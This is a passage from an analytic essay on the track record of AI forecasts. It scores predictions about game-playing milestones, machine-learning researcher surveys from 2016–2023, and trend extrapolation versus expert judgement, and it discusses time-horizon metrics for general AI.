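- Most of the voters were not the famous scientists on the programme. Communications of the ACM's *In Honor of Alan Turing* counts 32 winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, among about 1,050 other people from all branches of computer science.

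Nobody polled the audience before Thompson spoke, either, so we can't tell how much his story changed the answers. The audience was probably too pessimistic, and the story probably contributed. The episode is therefore a plausible example of how remembering that forecasts for one game were too early can lead people to make forecasts for the next that are too late, but we can't tell from it how often this happens or how large the effect is.

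### Where the collected forecasts of general AI came from

A large collection of forecasts seems safer than a handful of quotations, but people can assemble one selectively too. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 individual forecasts of general AI and sorted them by source:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen came from a fairly close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, or corresponded with people who did.
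- Twenty-three came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

That is 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but 65 minus 46 is 19.) Kruel's interviewees were varied, including a leading mathematician and a historian, so his interviews resemble a small survey. The futurists regularly talked to one another, so their 18 forecasts are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones.

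Part of the pattern comes from how the forecasts were found. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with risks from AI, assembled the original collection. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that people in other circles, such as academic machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. The collection also contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolations of computer power.

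The rules for recording forecasts also caused problems. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor had bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, by convincing people in conversation that it was human, before 2029. AI Impacts points out that the MIRI data included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. AI Impacts has since tried to remove such cases.

Selective quotation can affect claims about how people forecast general AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted it was 15 to 25 years away. This pattern may reflect a general human habit, but it may also reflect who published predictions and who searched for them.

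### Fixing the list in advance

The remedy is to choose which forecasts count before anyone knows how they turned out, and then score them all. This usually means using a survey, because its participants and questions are chosen in advance. AI Impacts argues that surveys are also less affected by the publication filters, since people are asked for their forecasts and don't need a striking opinion to take part. Scoring has to include answers that don't give a date. In the 1989 chess poll, at least one person said "never", and the average date of 2005 covers only those who named a year.

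The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues provides such a list, with 32 specific milestones. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) calculated that moving all the dates for narrow tasks later or sooner by a factor of 1.5 would have made them less accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Neither result fits the claim that experts habitually predict milestones too early or too late.

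A fixed list doesn't remove every bias. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who join a field tend to be optimistic about it, and a survey of the field will reflect that optimism. Writers can also pick whichever survey suits them, just as they pick quotations. To prevent that, they need to set a rule for which lists to include before looking at the scores, and report every list that meets it.

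## Scoring complete lists of forecasts

A *complete list* is a set of forecasts made together and then scored together. Two sets of forecasts about games meet this standard fairly well: the lists that specialists in game programming made in 1990 and 2000, and a series of surveys that machine-learning researchers have answered since 2016.

### The game programmers' lists

*Which games will survive?* (Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg, 1991) forecast how well programs would play 16 games in the year 2000. It appeared in the volume from the second Computer Olympiad, held in London in August 1990. *Games Solved: Now and in the Future* (van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck, 2002) contains a successor list, made in 2000 for the year 2010.

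Both lists use five levels. "Amateur" is the lowest. A "grandmaster" program beats most human players, a "world champion" program equals the best human, and an "over champion" program is definitely better than the best human. The highest level is "solved". Hsu (2015), in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, reproduces both lists and dates many of the outcomes. (This is Tsan-sheng Hsu, not Deep Blue's Feng-hsiung Hsu.)

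In the table, "right" means that programs had reached the forecast level by the deadline but had not exceeded it. "Early" means that they fell short of that level, and "late" means that they exceeded it.

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | Result | Forecast for 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-four | Solved | Already solved | Not listed | |
| Qubic | Solved | Already solved | Not listed | |
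| Nine men's morris | Solved | Right | Not listed | |
| Go-moku | Solved | Right | Not listed | |
| Awari | Solved | Early | Solved | Right |
| Checkers | Over champion | Right | Solved | Right |
| Renju | Over champion | Late | Not listed | |
| Othello | Over champion | Right | Solved | Early |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Right | Over champion | Already there |
| Backgammon | Over champion | Early | Over champion | Right |
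| Chess | World champion | Right | Over champion | Right |
| Draughts (10×10) | World champion | Unclear | Over champion | Unclear |
| Go (9×9) | Grandmaster | Unclear | World champion | Unclear |
| Chinese chess | Grandmaster | Unclear | World champion | Early |
| Bridge | Grandmaster | Unclear | Grandmaster | Unclear |
| Go (19×19) | Amateur | Right | Amateur | Right |
| Shogi | Not listed | | Grandmaster | Unclear |
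| Hex | Not listed | | World champion | Unclear |
| Amazons | Not listed | | World champion | Unclear |
| Lines of Action | Not listed | | Over champion | Unclear |

Some of the correct forecasts in the 1990 list were bold at the time. Matthew Ginsberg, who organised an exhibition of game programs in 1997, told Science News (1997) that ten years earlier no computer had been close to championship level at any of the games on show, which included chess, checkers, Othello and Scrabble. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) reports that programs for checkers, Othello and Scrabble had overtaken the best people, and that those for chess and backgammon were about level with the world champion. The chess forecast was therefore right, but the backgammon forecast was slightly early, because Allis and colleagues had expected backgammon programs to be clearly better than any human.

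The other errors on the 1990 list were also small. Researchers solved awari, an African board game, in 2002, two years after the deadline. Renju, a stricter form of five-in-a-row, was solved in 2000, although the forecast had been only that programs would outplay the champion.

The boldest correct forecast on the list for 2010 was checkers, which the University of Alberta team finished solving in April 2007. The Othello forecast was wrong, because in 2015 Hsu still listed only a version on a smaller, 6×6 board as solved. He wrote that Chinese chess programs had played at a high professional grade since 2007, but still described the game as "in progress".

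Eleven entries have no clear result. Five of these are unclear because of the term "grandmaster", since a program that beats most casual players may still lose to every professional. In shogi, for example, a program beat a woman professional in 2010 and another beat a 68-year-old former champion soon afterwards, but neither win is strong evidence of how the programs would have done against the best players. Top-level draughts games nearly always end in draws, so small differences in strength are hard to detect. Few people compete seriously at Hex, Amazons, Lines of Action or Go on the small board, so it is hard to say how good the best human was.

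Connect-four, Qubic and Scrabble had already reached their forecast levels, so their entries weren't really forecasts. Of the other 28 entries, 12 were right, four were too early, one was too late and 11 were unclear. Even if every unclear entry was too early, the specialists got 12 out of 28 right. So they were decent forecasters, and their errors were mostly from expecting too much.

This record is very different from Simon's, and the forecasters' position may explain part of the difference. Victor Allis had solved connect-four in 1988 and went on to solve go-moku in 1995, so one of the correct forecasts partly described his own plans.

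Both lists correctly predicted that programs would play full-size Go at amateur level. Hsu rates the best programs of 2010 at 1 dan, the lowest of the stronger amateur grades. The specialists' low expectations for Go were accurate for twenty years before they failed, and the score doesn't reflect that failure because it came after the second list's deadline. This is a weakness of lists that record a level at only one date, since they can't show how wrong a forecaster would have been about later years.

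### How the surveys worked

Surveys collect dates, so they can show the size of an error as well as its direction. In 2016 Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The team gave each of the 32 milestones to a random group of 24 to 52 people. Some respondents named the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the *fixed-probability* form of the question). Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within set numbers of years (the *fixed-year* form). The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

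"Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach the milestone in less than a year if it chose to. These forecasts are hard to refute, because a milestone might be feasible even if nobody has tried to reach it. A partly different team ran the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* and asked instead when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". They analysed forecasts from 296 researchers, with an average of 36.5 per milestone.

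*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two repeats of the original survey, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 round has by far the most solid data on individual tasks, with around 250 estimates for each. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers another round, from 2024, and its headline describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

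### The forecasts about games

The *error ratio* is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. A forecast was too early if its ratio is above 1 and too late if it is below 1. If a milestone is still unmet at the time of scoring, the wait so far gives only a minimum for the ratio.

The dates below for the 2016 survey come from the median waits that Grace and colleagues published, counted from mid-2016. The dates for the 2022 survey, and the judgements that milestones were unmet in mid-2023, come from the writer Scott Alexander's scoring of both surveys in Asterisk.

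| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome | Error ratio for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker: good enough to win the World Series | Start of 2020 | 2027 | Met in July 2019 | 0.9 |
| Atari: beat professional testers at all games | 2025 | 2027 | March 2020, disputed | 0.4 if it counts |
| StarCraft II: beat the best players | 2022 | 2025 | Unmet in mid-2023 | Above 1.1 |
| Angry Birds: beat the best players | 2019 | 2024 | Unmet in mid-2023 | Above 2.3 |
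| Go: beat the best after equal practice | 2034 | 2032 | Unmet in mid-2023 | Not yet due |

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players act continuously and can't see everything their opponent does. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019, but it did not beat the very best. Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, looks like the easiest item on the list, but its forecast was the least accurate, though no large developer seems to have tried hard at it.

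Researchers' 2016 forecasts about games were about right once, too early twice, and either too early or too late on Atari, depending on who scored them. The researchers answered only weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when they had fresh reason to expect more such victories. Whether or not Go specialists underestimated machines before the match, machine learning researchers did not keep underestimating them at games afterward.

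### Why scorers disagree

The clearest disagreement is over the Atari milestone. The 2019 team counted it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark for Atari games, but Alexander marked it as unmet three years later. Both judgments fit the wording, since "all Atari games" might mean the games in the benchmark or every game ever made for the console. The 2016 forecast was about five years too late if Agent57 counts, but too early if it doesn't and nothing else had met the milestone by the end of 2025.

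Even the forecast dates depend on the scorer, who has to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and then how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. The 2019 team combined them by taking the median of each number that defines a curve, which gives less weight to extreme answers. Applying this method to the 2016 answers moves the Atari date from 2025 to late 2033 and the poker date from the start of 2020 to mid-2021. Alexander, who used median predictions, dates the equal-practice Go forecast to 2024 or 2025, nearly ten years before the published figure, so by his date the forecast has already come due.

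With that much freedom, a difference of a year or two is weak evidence. Totals across many milestones are more reliable, and two exist for the 2016 survey.

In the better-known count, from June 2023, Alexander found that researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late. By the dates in his table, the early group is slightly larger. Five milestones were still unmet after their forecast dates: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Two more, sorting long lists and answering simple factual questions, were met a year late. That makes seven, without counting near misses such as translation, which was due in 2023.

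After this correction, the numbers of early and late errors are still roughly equal. But three of the seven early errors are about games, while all six late errors are about language, speech, images or computer code. Researchers expected a little too much of game-playing programs and robots and too little of the systems that became chatbots.

The 2019 team's total weakly suggests that the 2016 respondents expected milestones too early, the opposite of the error in the usual Go story. By the team's method, the respondents should have expected 3.92 milestones by the start of 2022, and the team counted two, poker and Atari. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval around 3.92 ran from one to seven. Alexander also dates two more milestones on the team's list, grouping unfamiliar images and writing simple Python programs, to 2021. Adding those makes four, almost exactly the number expected,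 so the total may not be evidence of early errors at all.

### What went wrong in 2022

The 2022 survey repeated the questions from 2016, including some about milestones that AI had already reached. Its respondents predicted the poker milestone for 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They also predicted that AI would group images and write simple Python programs in 2025, but Alexander dates both milestones to 2021.

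Respondents who saw an old achievement on the form may have assumed that it meant something harder, which would excuse these errors. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones that had still been open, according to the judges whose rulings Alexander reports. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's overall score for this round is nine milestones sooner than expected and none later or on time. No milestone could have been scored as later or on time, because he was scoring in 2023 and the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024. Any milestone already reached had to count as sooner than expected. His count of milestones that fell outside the respondents' 90% intervals is better evidence. He found eight among the nine, compared with only one in the 2016 round, Angry Birds. Bad luck can explain a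 wrong median, but eight events that respondents thought very unlikely are hard to attribute to luck, even though several of them depended on the same chatbot.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten, and give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. If they had given exactly the same number in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, every forecast date would have moved six years later, whereas none would have moved if they had kept to their original dates. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because the numbers they usually give happened to match the progress that followed.

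The 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT but corrected their forecasts only a little. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved an average of one year earlier. Of the 18 tasks they compare with 2016, 15 still had later dates than in the original survey. Other groups have since forecast progress too late as well. One expert panel's median forecast for a hard coding benchmark in 2026 was 14%, but a model soon scored 33% on one set of its problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

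### Mathematics

The biggest clear error in the 2016 survey is about mathematics rather than games. One milestone was to do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. The published median date for this is 2050, and the date in Asterisk is 2051. Another milestone was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, including coming up with the theorems. The published median for this is about 2060, and Alexander's date is 2066.

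In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. The best human score was 90. The model worked on the problems after solutions were public, so a strict scorer might want a result from a live contest. That could change the date by about a year, which is small compared with the forecast's error of about 25 years.

That makes the error ratio for the Putnam about 0.3. Measured in years, no game on the list has an error close to the Putnam's. The largest late error on a game is about five years, for Atari, and only if Agent57 counts.

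The research mathematics milestone is harder to score. It requires a system to routinely produce publishable theorems that it thought of itself, so one proof, however impressive, would not be enough to meet it.

Comparing only the Putnam with the games would be selective citation again. A forecast for 2050 can't yet have proved too early, so any forecast that distant that has already failed must have been too late. The comparison should therefore include every long forecast on the list. Only three of the 32 milestones had a median wait of more than 20 years: research mathematics, the Putnam, and writing a New York Times bestseller. AI reached at least the Putnam milestone within about ten years.

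That gives some reason to think the survey's date for general AI is too late, because general AI was also one of the distant forecasts, at 45 years. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one contest whose problems have known solutions. Researchers had also begun to correct their forecasts before a model reached that standard. The Putnam date was 29 years earlier in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 survey, and by 2022 it was 2027, only about two years too late. The 2022 respondents also moved the date for research mathematics earlier, to 2037.

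### Whether accurate forecasters expect general AI sooner

Both the chess argument and the Go argument assume that forecasters carry their habits from one question to another. If they do, people who expect milestones early should also expect general AI early, and it would be useful to know what dates the most accurate forecasters give for general AI.

The 2019 team said it planned to score individual researchers as more milestones came due and compare their accuracy with their dates for general AI. No result seems to have appeared. The test would be hard to do well because each respondent gave dates for only three milestones. A person's score could rest on one or two outcomes, too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky guesser.

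The team did run a simpler test that can be done before any outcomes are known. It checked whether respondents who gave later dates for milestones also gave later dates for human-level AI, and found no correlation (the p-values were about 0.7 and 0.8 in two versions of the analysis). With so few answers per person, the test could easily have missed a modest link, and most of the milestones were not games. But a strong general tendency towards optimism or pessimism should have produced a correlation. The result is evidence against adjusting a researcher's date for general AI because that researcher was wrong about a game.

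### The framing effect

The surveys asked about general AI in two ways, as the automation of every *task* and of every *occupation*. In 2016 the 50% date was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, a gap of 77 years that makes the errors on games look small.

The second date should not be later than the first. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet the gap appeared again in each repeat of the survey:

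| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences in how the survey presented the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That probably made them focus on the hardest cases. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

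Forecasts for single jobs show the same inconsistency. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of machines doing *every* task within 30 years. Respondents from the same region thought it would take 109 years to automate the job of an AI researcher, which consists of some of those tasks.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who named a year for a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks put it 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A third method used researchers' estimates of how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they joined it, and projected that rate forwards. Its median was 19 years.

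Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. That makes it hard to know which forecast a correction based on games should apply to. Someone who wants to take ten years off the researchers' forecast because of Go first has to decide which of two forecasts represents the researchers' view, and in 2023 the two were still 69 years apart.

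## Comparing the methods of forecasting

*Trend extrapolation* means extending a measured series, such as playing strength by year, until it reaches a target level. *Expert judgement* means a specialist's overall impression, without a stated calculation. Survey respondents with no settled date in mind can give answers decades apart when the wording of the question changes. Forecasters who calculate a date are less affected by wording, because the calculation gives the same date however the question is phrased. People applied both methods to chess and Go, sometimes in the same year and from the same facts, so the methods' errors can be compared.

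### Extending a line in chess

Chess suits extrapolation because players have numerical ratings of their strength, called *Elo ratings*, based on their results against one another. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. Programs that play against people get ratings on the same scale, so one graph can show both the machines and the world champion.

The usual example is from *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The calculation has four steps:

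1. Plot the rating of the best program in each year.
2. Measure the slope. Kurzweil put it at about 45 points a year.
3. Find the target. The champion's rating was around 2,800 and hardly moved from year to year.
4. Divide the gap by the slope. A gap of about 360 points in 1990 closes in eight years, which gives 1998.

Deep Blue won in 1997. The slope also fits the longer record. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) shows chess programs' ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or at least 46 points a year. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated a similar trend in their 1995 textbook and correctly predicted 1997. Their forecast was much easier because it looked only two years ahead.

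This calculation is fairly robust to mistakes. If Kurzweil had misjudged the champion's rating by 45 points, his date would have moved by one year. If the true slope had been 35 points a year instead of 45, the calculation would have given the year 2000.

The choice of target matters more. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* uses a Swedish list of computer ratings, on which the best program did not pass the best human until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851. By that standard, Kurzweil's forecast was eight years too early. The Swedish list covers programs that people could run on ordinary computers, so it leaves out Deep Blue, which was a one-off machine. Winning one short match is also easier than holding a higher rating, because the weaker player sometimes wins. Kurzweil forecast that a computer would beat the champion, so it seems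 fair to count his forecast as a hit, but a critic who preferred the rating list could count it as a miss from the same data.

### One trend in Go and several dates

Go players mostly describe strength by grade. Amateurs work up through the kyu grades and then the dan grades, and each step is worth about one handicap stone. The weaker player has these stones on the board at the start. Professionals have their own dan grades, which are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a professional grade as a third of a stone, and a professional 9-dan as equal to an amateur 9-dan.

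Zen was a leading Go program around 2011 and played people on the KGS server. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a 2012 blog post, lists its rank there as 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012. Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that superhuman play was four years away, which was one year too early. Zen's ranks alone give nearly the same answer, since five more grades at 1⅓ grades a year would take 3¾ years.

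In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also used a trend, of about one dan a year, and concluded that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. That rate is only slightly lower than Zen's, so it can't explain most of the difference. Bostrom put Zen at 6-dan in fast games in 2012. On computer-go.info's scale, that is three stones below a 9-dan professional, so a program gaining one stone a year would reach that level in 2015.

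A forecast of a decade at one dan a year implies that a program has about ten grades left to climb. A 6-dan amateur is roughly that far below a 9-dan professional if each professional grade counts as a full step, since there is one more amateur grade to climb and then nine professional ones. But the nine professional grades together span less than three stones. Bostrom probably counted each as a full step, though he may just have assumed that progress would slow near the top. Grace likewise found that ratings near the top of Go seem closer together than lower ones.

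Yamashita's target of 9-dan was also somewhat too low for beating Lee Sedol, because the rank covers both the world champion and many professionals who would lose to him. At Zen's pace, each extra stone of strength would have added about nine months to the forecast.

An extrapolation depends on the series of results used as well as the target. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals, whom computer-go.info treats as amateur 6-dans, each gave the leading program, Handtalk, an 11-stone handicap. If that was the right handicap, programs improved by about ten grades over the next 14 years, half as fast as Zen was improving. Handicap matches against professionals suggest an even slower rate of one stone in three years. Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with four stones in 2013. Computer-go.info records that Zen beat the 9-dan professional Koichi Kobayashi with three in March 2016,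 about a week after AlphaGo finished beating Lee Sedol.

| Series | Rate | Gap to a 9-dan professional | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen's rank on KGS, 2009–2012 | 1⅓ grades a year | 4 grades in 2012 | 2015 |
| Handtalk in 1997 to Zen in 2012 | 0.7 grades a year | 4 grades in 2012 | About 2018 |
| Bostrom's trend, professional grades at full size | 1 grade a year | About 10 grades in 2014 | About 2024 |
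| Handicap wins, 2013–2016 | 1 stone in 3 years | 3 stones in 2016 | About 2025 |

Two single games are a poor data series, because a win shows only that the handicap was large enough. But Coulom had seen this kind of evidence firsthand when he guessed ten years.

Yamashita's accuracy was also partly luck. The line he drew in 2011 came out nearly right because a slowdown in progress and a later jump roughly cancelled out. Brundage notes that the best KGS rank rose more slowly in the years before AlphaGo, and that anyone who had repeated the calculation around the start of 2015 would probably have got a later date. Then programs began to use neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan in January 2016. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) shows a similar pattern on a server where programs play one another: slow progress from 2006 to 2012, a gap while the server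 was down, and a big jump on the full-size board in 2016.

### Judgement on the same questions

A forum thread from about 2011, *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, offers a comparison with Yamashita. One Go player noted that Zen had reached 1-dan only about two years earlier, called the progress "stunning", and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. The player had noticed the trend but didn't use it to work out the date. At the pace described, two grades a year, the remaining four grades would have taken two years.

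David Levy also set a trend aside when he answered the 1989 poll. The forecast from his earlier chess graph was off by only three years, but the date he gave in the poll was 17 years too late.

The table sorts the dated forecasts for beating the champion by method. An error ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too early.

| Forecaster | Game | Method | Predicted date | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
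| Levy, 1986 | Chess | Extrapolation | 1994 | 1.4 |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Chess | Extrapolation | 1998 | 0.9 |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | Chess | Extrapolation | 1997 | 1.0 |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Go | Extrapolation | 2015 | 1.3 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Go | Extrapolation | About 2024 | 0.2 |
| Simon, 1957 | Chess | Judgement | 1967 | 4.0 |
| Thompson, about 1980 | Chess | Judgement | 2011 | 0.5 |
| Poll median, 1989 | Chess | Judgement | About 2000 | 0.7 |
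| Levy, 1989 | Chess | Judgement | 2014 | 0.3 |
| Adams, 1990 | Chess | Judgement | 1994 | 1.8 |
| Levy, from 1994 | Go | Judgement | About 2035 | 0.5 |
| Hut, 1997 | Go | Judgement | About 2097 | 0.2 |
| Forum poster, about 2011 | Go | Judgement | About 2021 | 0.5 |
| Coulom, 2014 | Go | Judgement | About 2024 | 0.2 |

Four of the five extrapolations were within three years of the event, compared with two of the nine judgements. This comparison overstates the advantage of extrapolation, because none of the extrapolations was made more than 11 years before the match, while Simon made his judgement 40 years before. Of the five judgements made in the last 11 years before each match, two were within three years. The median answer in the 1989 poll was at least as accurate as the forecast from Levy's graph.

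The show of hands at the Turing centenary was judgement too, but it gave no single date to put in the table.

Judgement can also do well when the forecaster has a reason to be careful. In 1997 Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts when programs would reach *shodan* (amateur 1-dan) and when they would beat the world champion. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a mailing-list post, reports that John Tromp, a researcher of about shodan strength, thought the answers were optimistic and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook took the bet for $1,000. Tromp won it in 2010, and Zen beat him by three games to one in January 2012. Tromp had picked a date 14 years ahead, and a program beat him only about a year after it. Pooled judgement also did fairly well at very short range. On the eve of the Lee Sedol match, forecasters on the public prediction sites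 Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

### Looking for failed extrapolations

The table may be biased by selective citation. People still cite Kurzweil's line because it was accurate, and they have little reason to cite lines that were wrong.

Some failures are easy to find. Bostrom's is one, and its error ratio is as bad as Coulom's. Another comes from Atari games, where researchers report a program's score as a percentage of a professional tester's. In April 2016 Miles Brundage drew two curves through the average score across several dozen games, one assuming steady growth and the other exponential growth. By the end of the year the average had reached 877%, above both. (He had not made a formal forecast from those curves, so a strict scorer would leave this one out.)

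Neither is as far out as Simon's forecast, but a failure rate needs a complete list, and Brundage went on to provide one.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored the probabilistic predictions about AI that he had published a year earlier. He used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22, which he called "slightly better than chance but not great". His sum has twelve terms, although he resolved only eleven forecasts. The extra term appears to be a sub-prediction that he had decided not to count, and without it the score is 0.21.

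Brundage's average score combines methods that differed greatly in accuracy. He made three of the forecasts by extending trends in Atari scores, and all three came true, for a Brier score of 0.12. The other eight score 0.25, the same as guessing. Those eight include his forecasts that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017 and that no human would beat AlphaGo, both of which he called freebies. All four of his misses were too optimistic. He attributed the misses on speech recognition and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to trusting a few optimistic experts. For a third, he had taken excitement around a research area as a sign that results were close.

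Brundage's Atari forecasts are the best evidence that extrapolation beats judgement, but they don't provide much. Two of the three were about the median score, which Brundage expected to be between 300% and 500%, and more tentatively between 400% and 500%. It reached 434%, but only through Ape-X, a system that used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best result with resources similar to the previous year's was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped with the scoring, said that none of the three forecasts would have come true on a like-for-like basis. The trend Brundage extrapolated depended partly on spending, and it continued because spending rose enough to sustain it.

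### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, argued that there was little reason to expect experts' judgement about general AI to be better than outsiders'. Experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and someone forecasting general AI gets no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 dated predictions, 62 from experts and 33 from others, and found the two groups indistinguishable. Both favoured dates 15 to 25 years away.

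Armstrong and Sotala's comparison was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and both researchers agreed. Sotala (2016), under the same title, explains that he had coded the data in one way and that their meaning was then misunderstood. Grace found the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

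AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, a later analysis of an edited version of the same collection, did find differences. People working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 between the least optimistic. People outside AI, other than futurists, gave even later dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* puts the median date for the whole edited collection at 2037, but this median depends heavily on how many people from each group are included.

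Neither the original finding nor the corrected one shows which group is more accurate. Both are about how far ahead people place an event that hasn't happened, and two groups can give different dates and be equally wrong. The best-known evidence that AI experts know no more than anyone else about timelines no longer holds, but nobody has shown that they know more.

Games allow a rough check of forecasting methods because the milestones have been reached. Hut, an astrophysicist, was 81 years out on Go, and Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, was eight years out, but each expected a wait about five times too long. Coulom did no better by this measure even though he was forecasting much closer to the event, when better evidence was available. Two forecasts can't settle the matter, but they suggest that knowing the programs well was not enough without a calculation. Armstrong and colleagues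 reached a similar view in 2014, that models do better than expert judgement, from five case studies of famous predictions about AI, none of them about a game.

### Scales and targets for general AI

Forecasters of computer chess had decades of ratings that showed steady improvement, and they knew the champion's rating. In Go the ratings were good enough, but forecasters disagreed about how far programs were from the champion, and that disagreement alone shifted their forecasts by most of a decade. Many extrapolations to general AI have also had an uncertain target. Armstrong and Sotala describe a common type that extends the growth of computing power until it matches some estimate for the human brain. The growth is well measured, but the brain estimate is a guess, and so is the assumption that enough computing power would produce general AI without new ideas.

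The 2020 research agenda said that no metric existed for progress towards human-level machine intelligence. There are now at least two candidates.

The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record of 174, and in September it had put the rise in the best score at about 14 points a year. Forecasters can extrapolate this trend, but nobody knows what score would correspond to general AI. If it were 200, general AI would be about two years away, and if it were 250, more than five. Chess players and chess programs got their ratings by playing each other, so Kasparov's 2,800 could serve as a target for programs. The index has no agreed score for a person who can do any intellectual job.

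*Time horizons*, from the evaluation organisation METR, come closer because they are measured in human work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in autumn 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028.

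The slope has been much less steady than the one in chess. In March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, METR estimated that it had been doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend would have predicted a 27-hour horizon around the end of 2027, about a year too late (allowing for METR's later changes to some of the tasks). If the horizon doubles every seven months from today's level, it will reach a working year in 2030 rather than 2028.

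The target is also uncertain. A working year is a natural threshold, but no finding links it, or any other task length, to general AI. A model with that horizon would still fail half of the year-long tasks, and METR's tasks are largely software. Extending the trend line gives a date for a software milestone, and a forecaster who wants a date for general AI must also judge how far apart the two are.

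## Comparing the types of game and the expected order of difficulty

A forecaster who generalizes from software tasks to general AI, or from chess to other tasks, needs to know whether forecasts go wrong in the same way for different kinds of task. Games can partly test this because they come in several types. If the type of game matters a lot, people using the same method should make different errors about poker and StarCraft than about chess.

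### Method and type of game

The grid below sorts forecasts by method and by four types of game. In real-time video games, play continues while the player thinks. In physics-based games, the player must predict how objects will move and fall. Surveys count as judgement because respondents showed no calculation.

| Type of game | Extrapolation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
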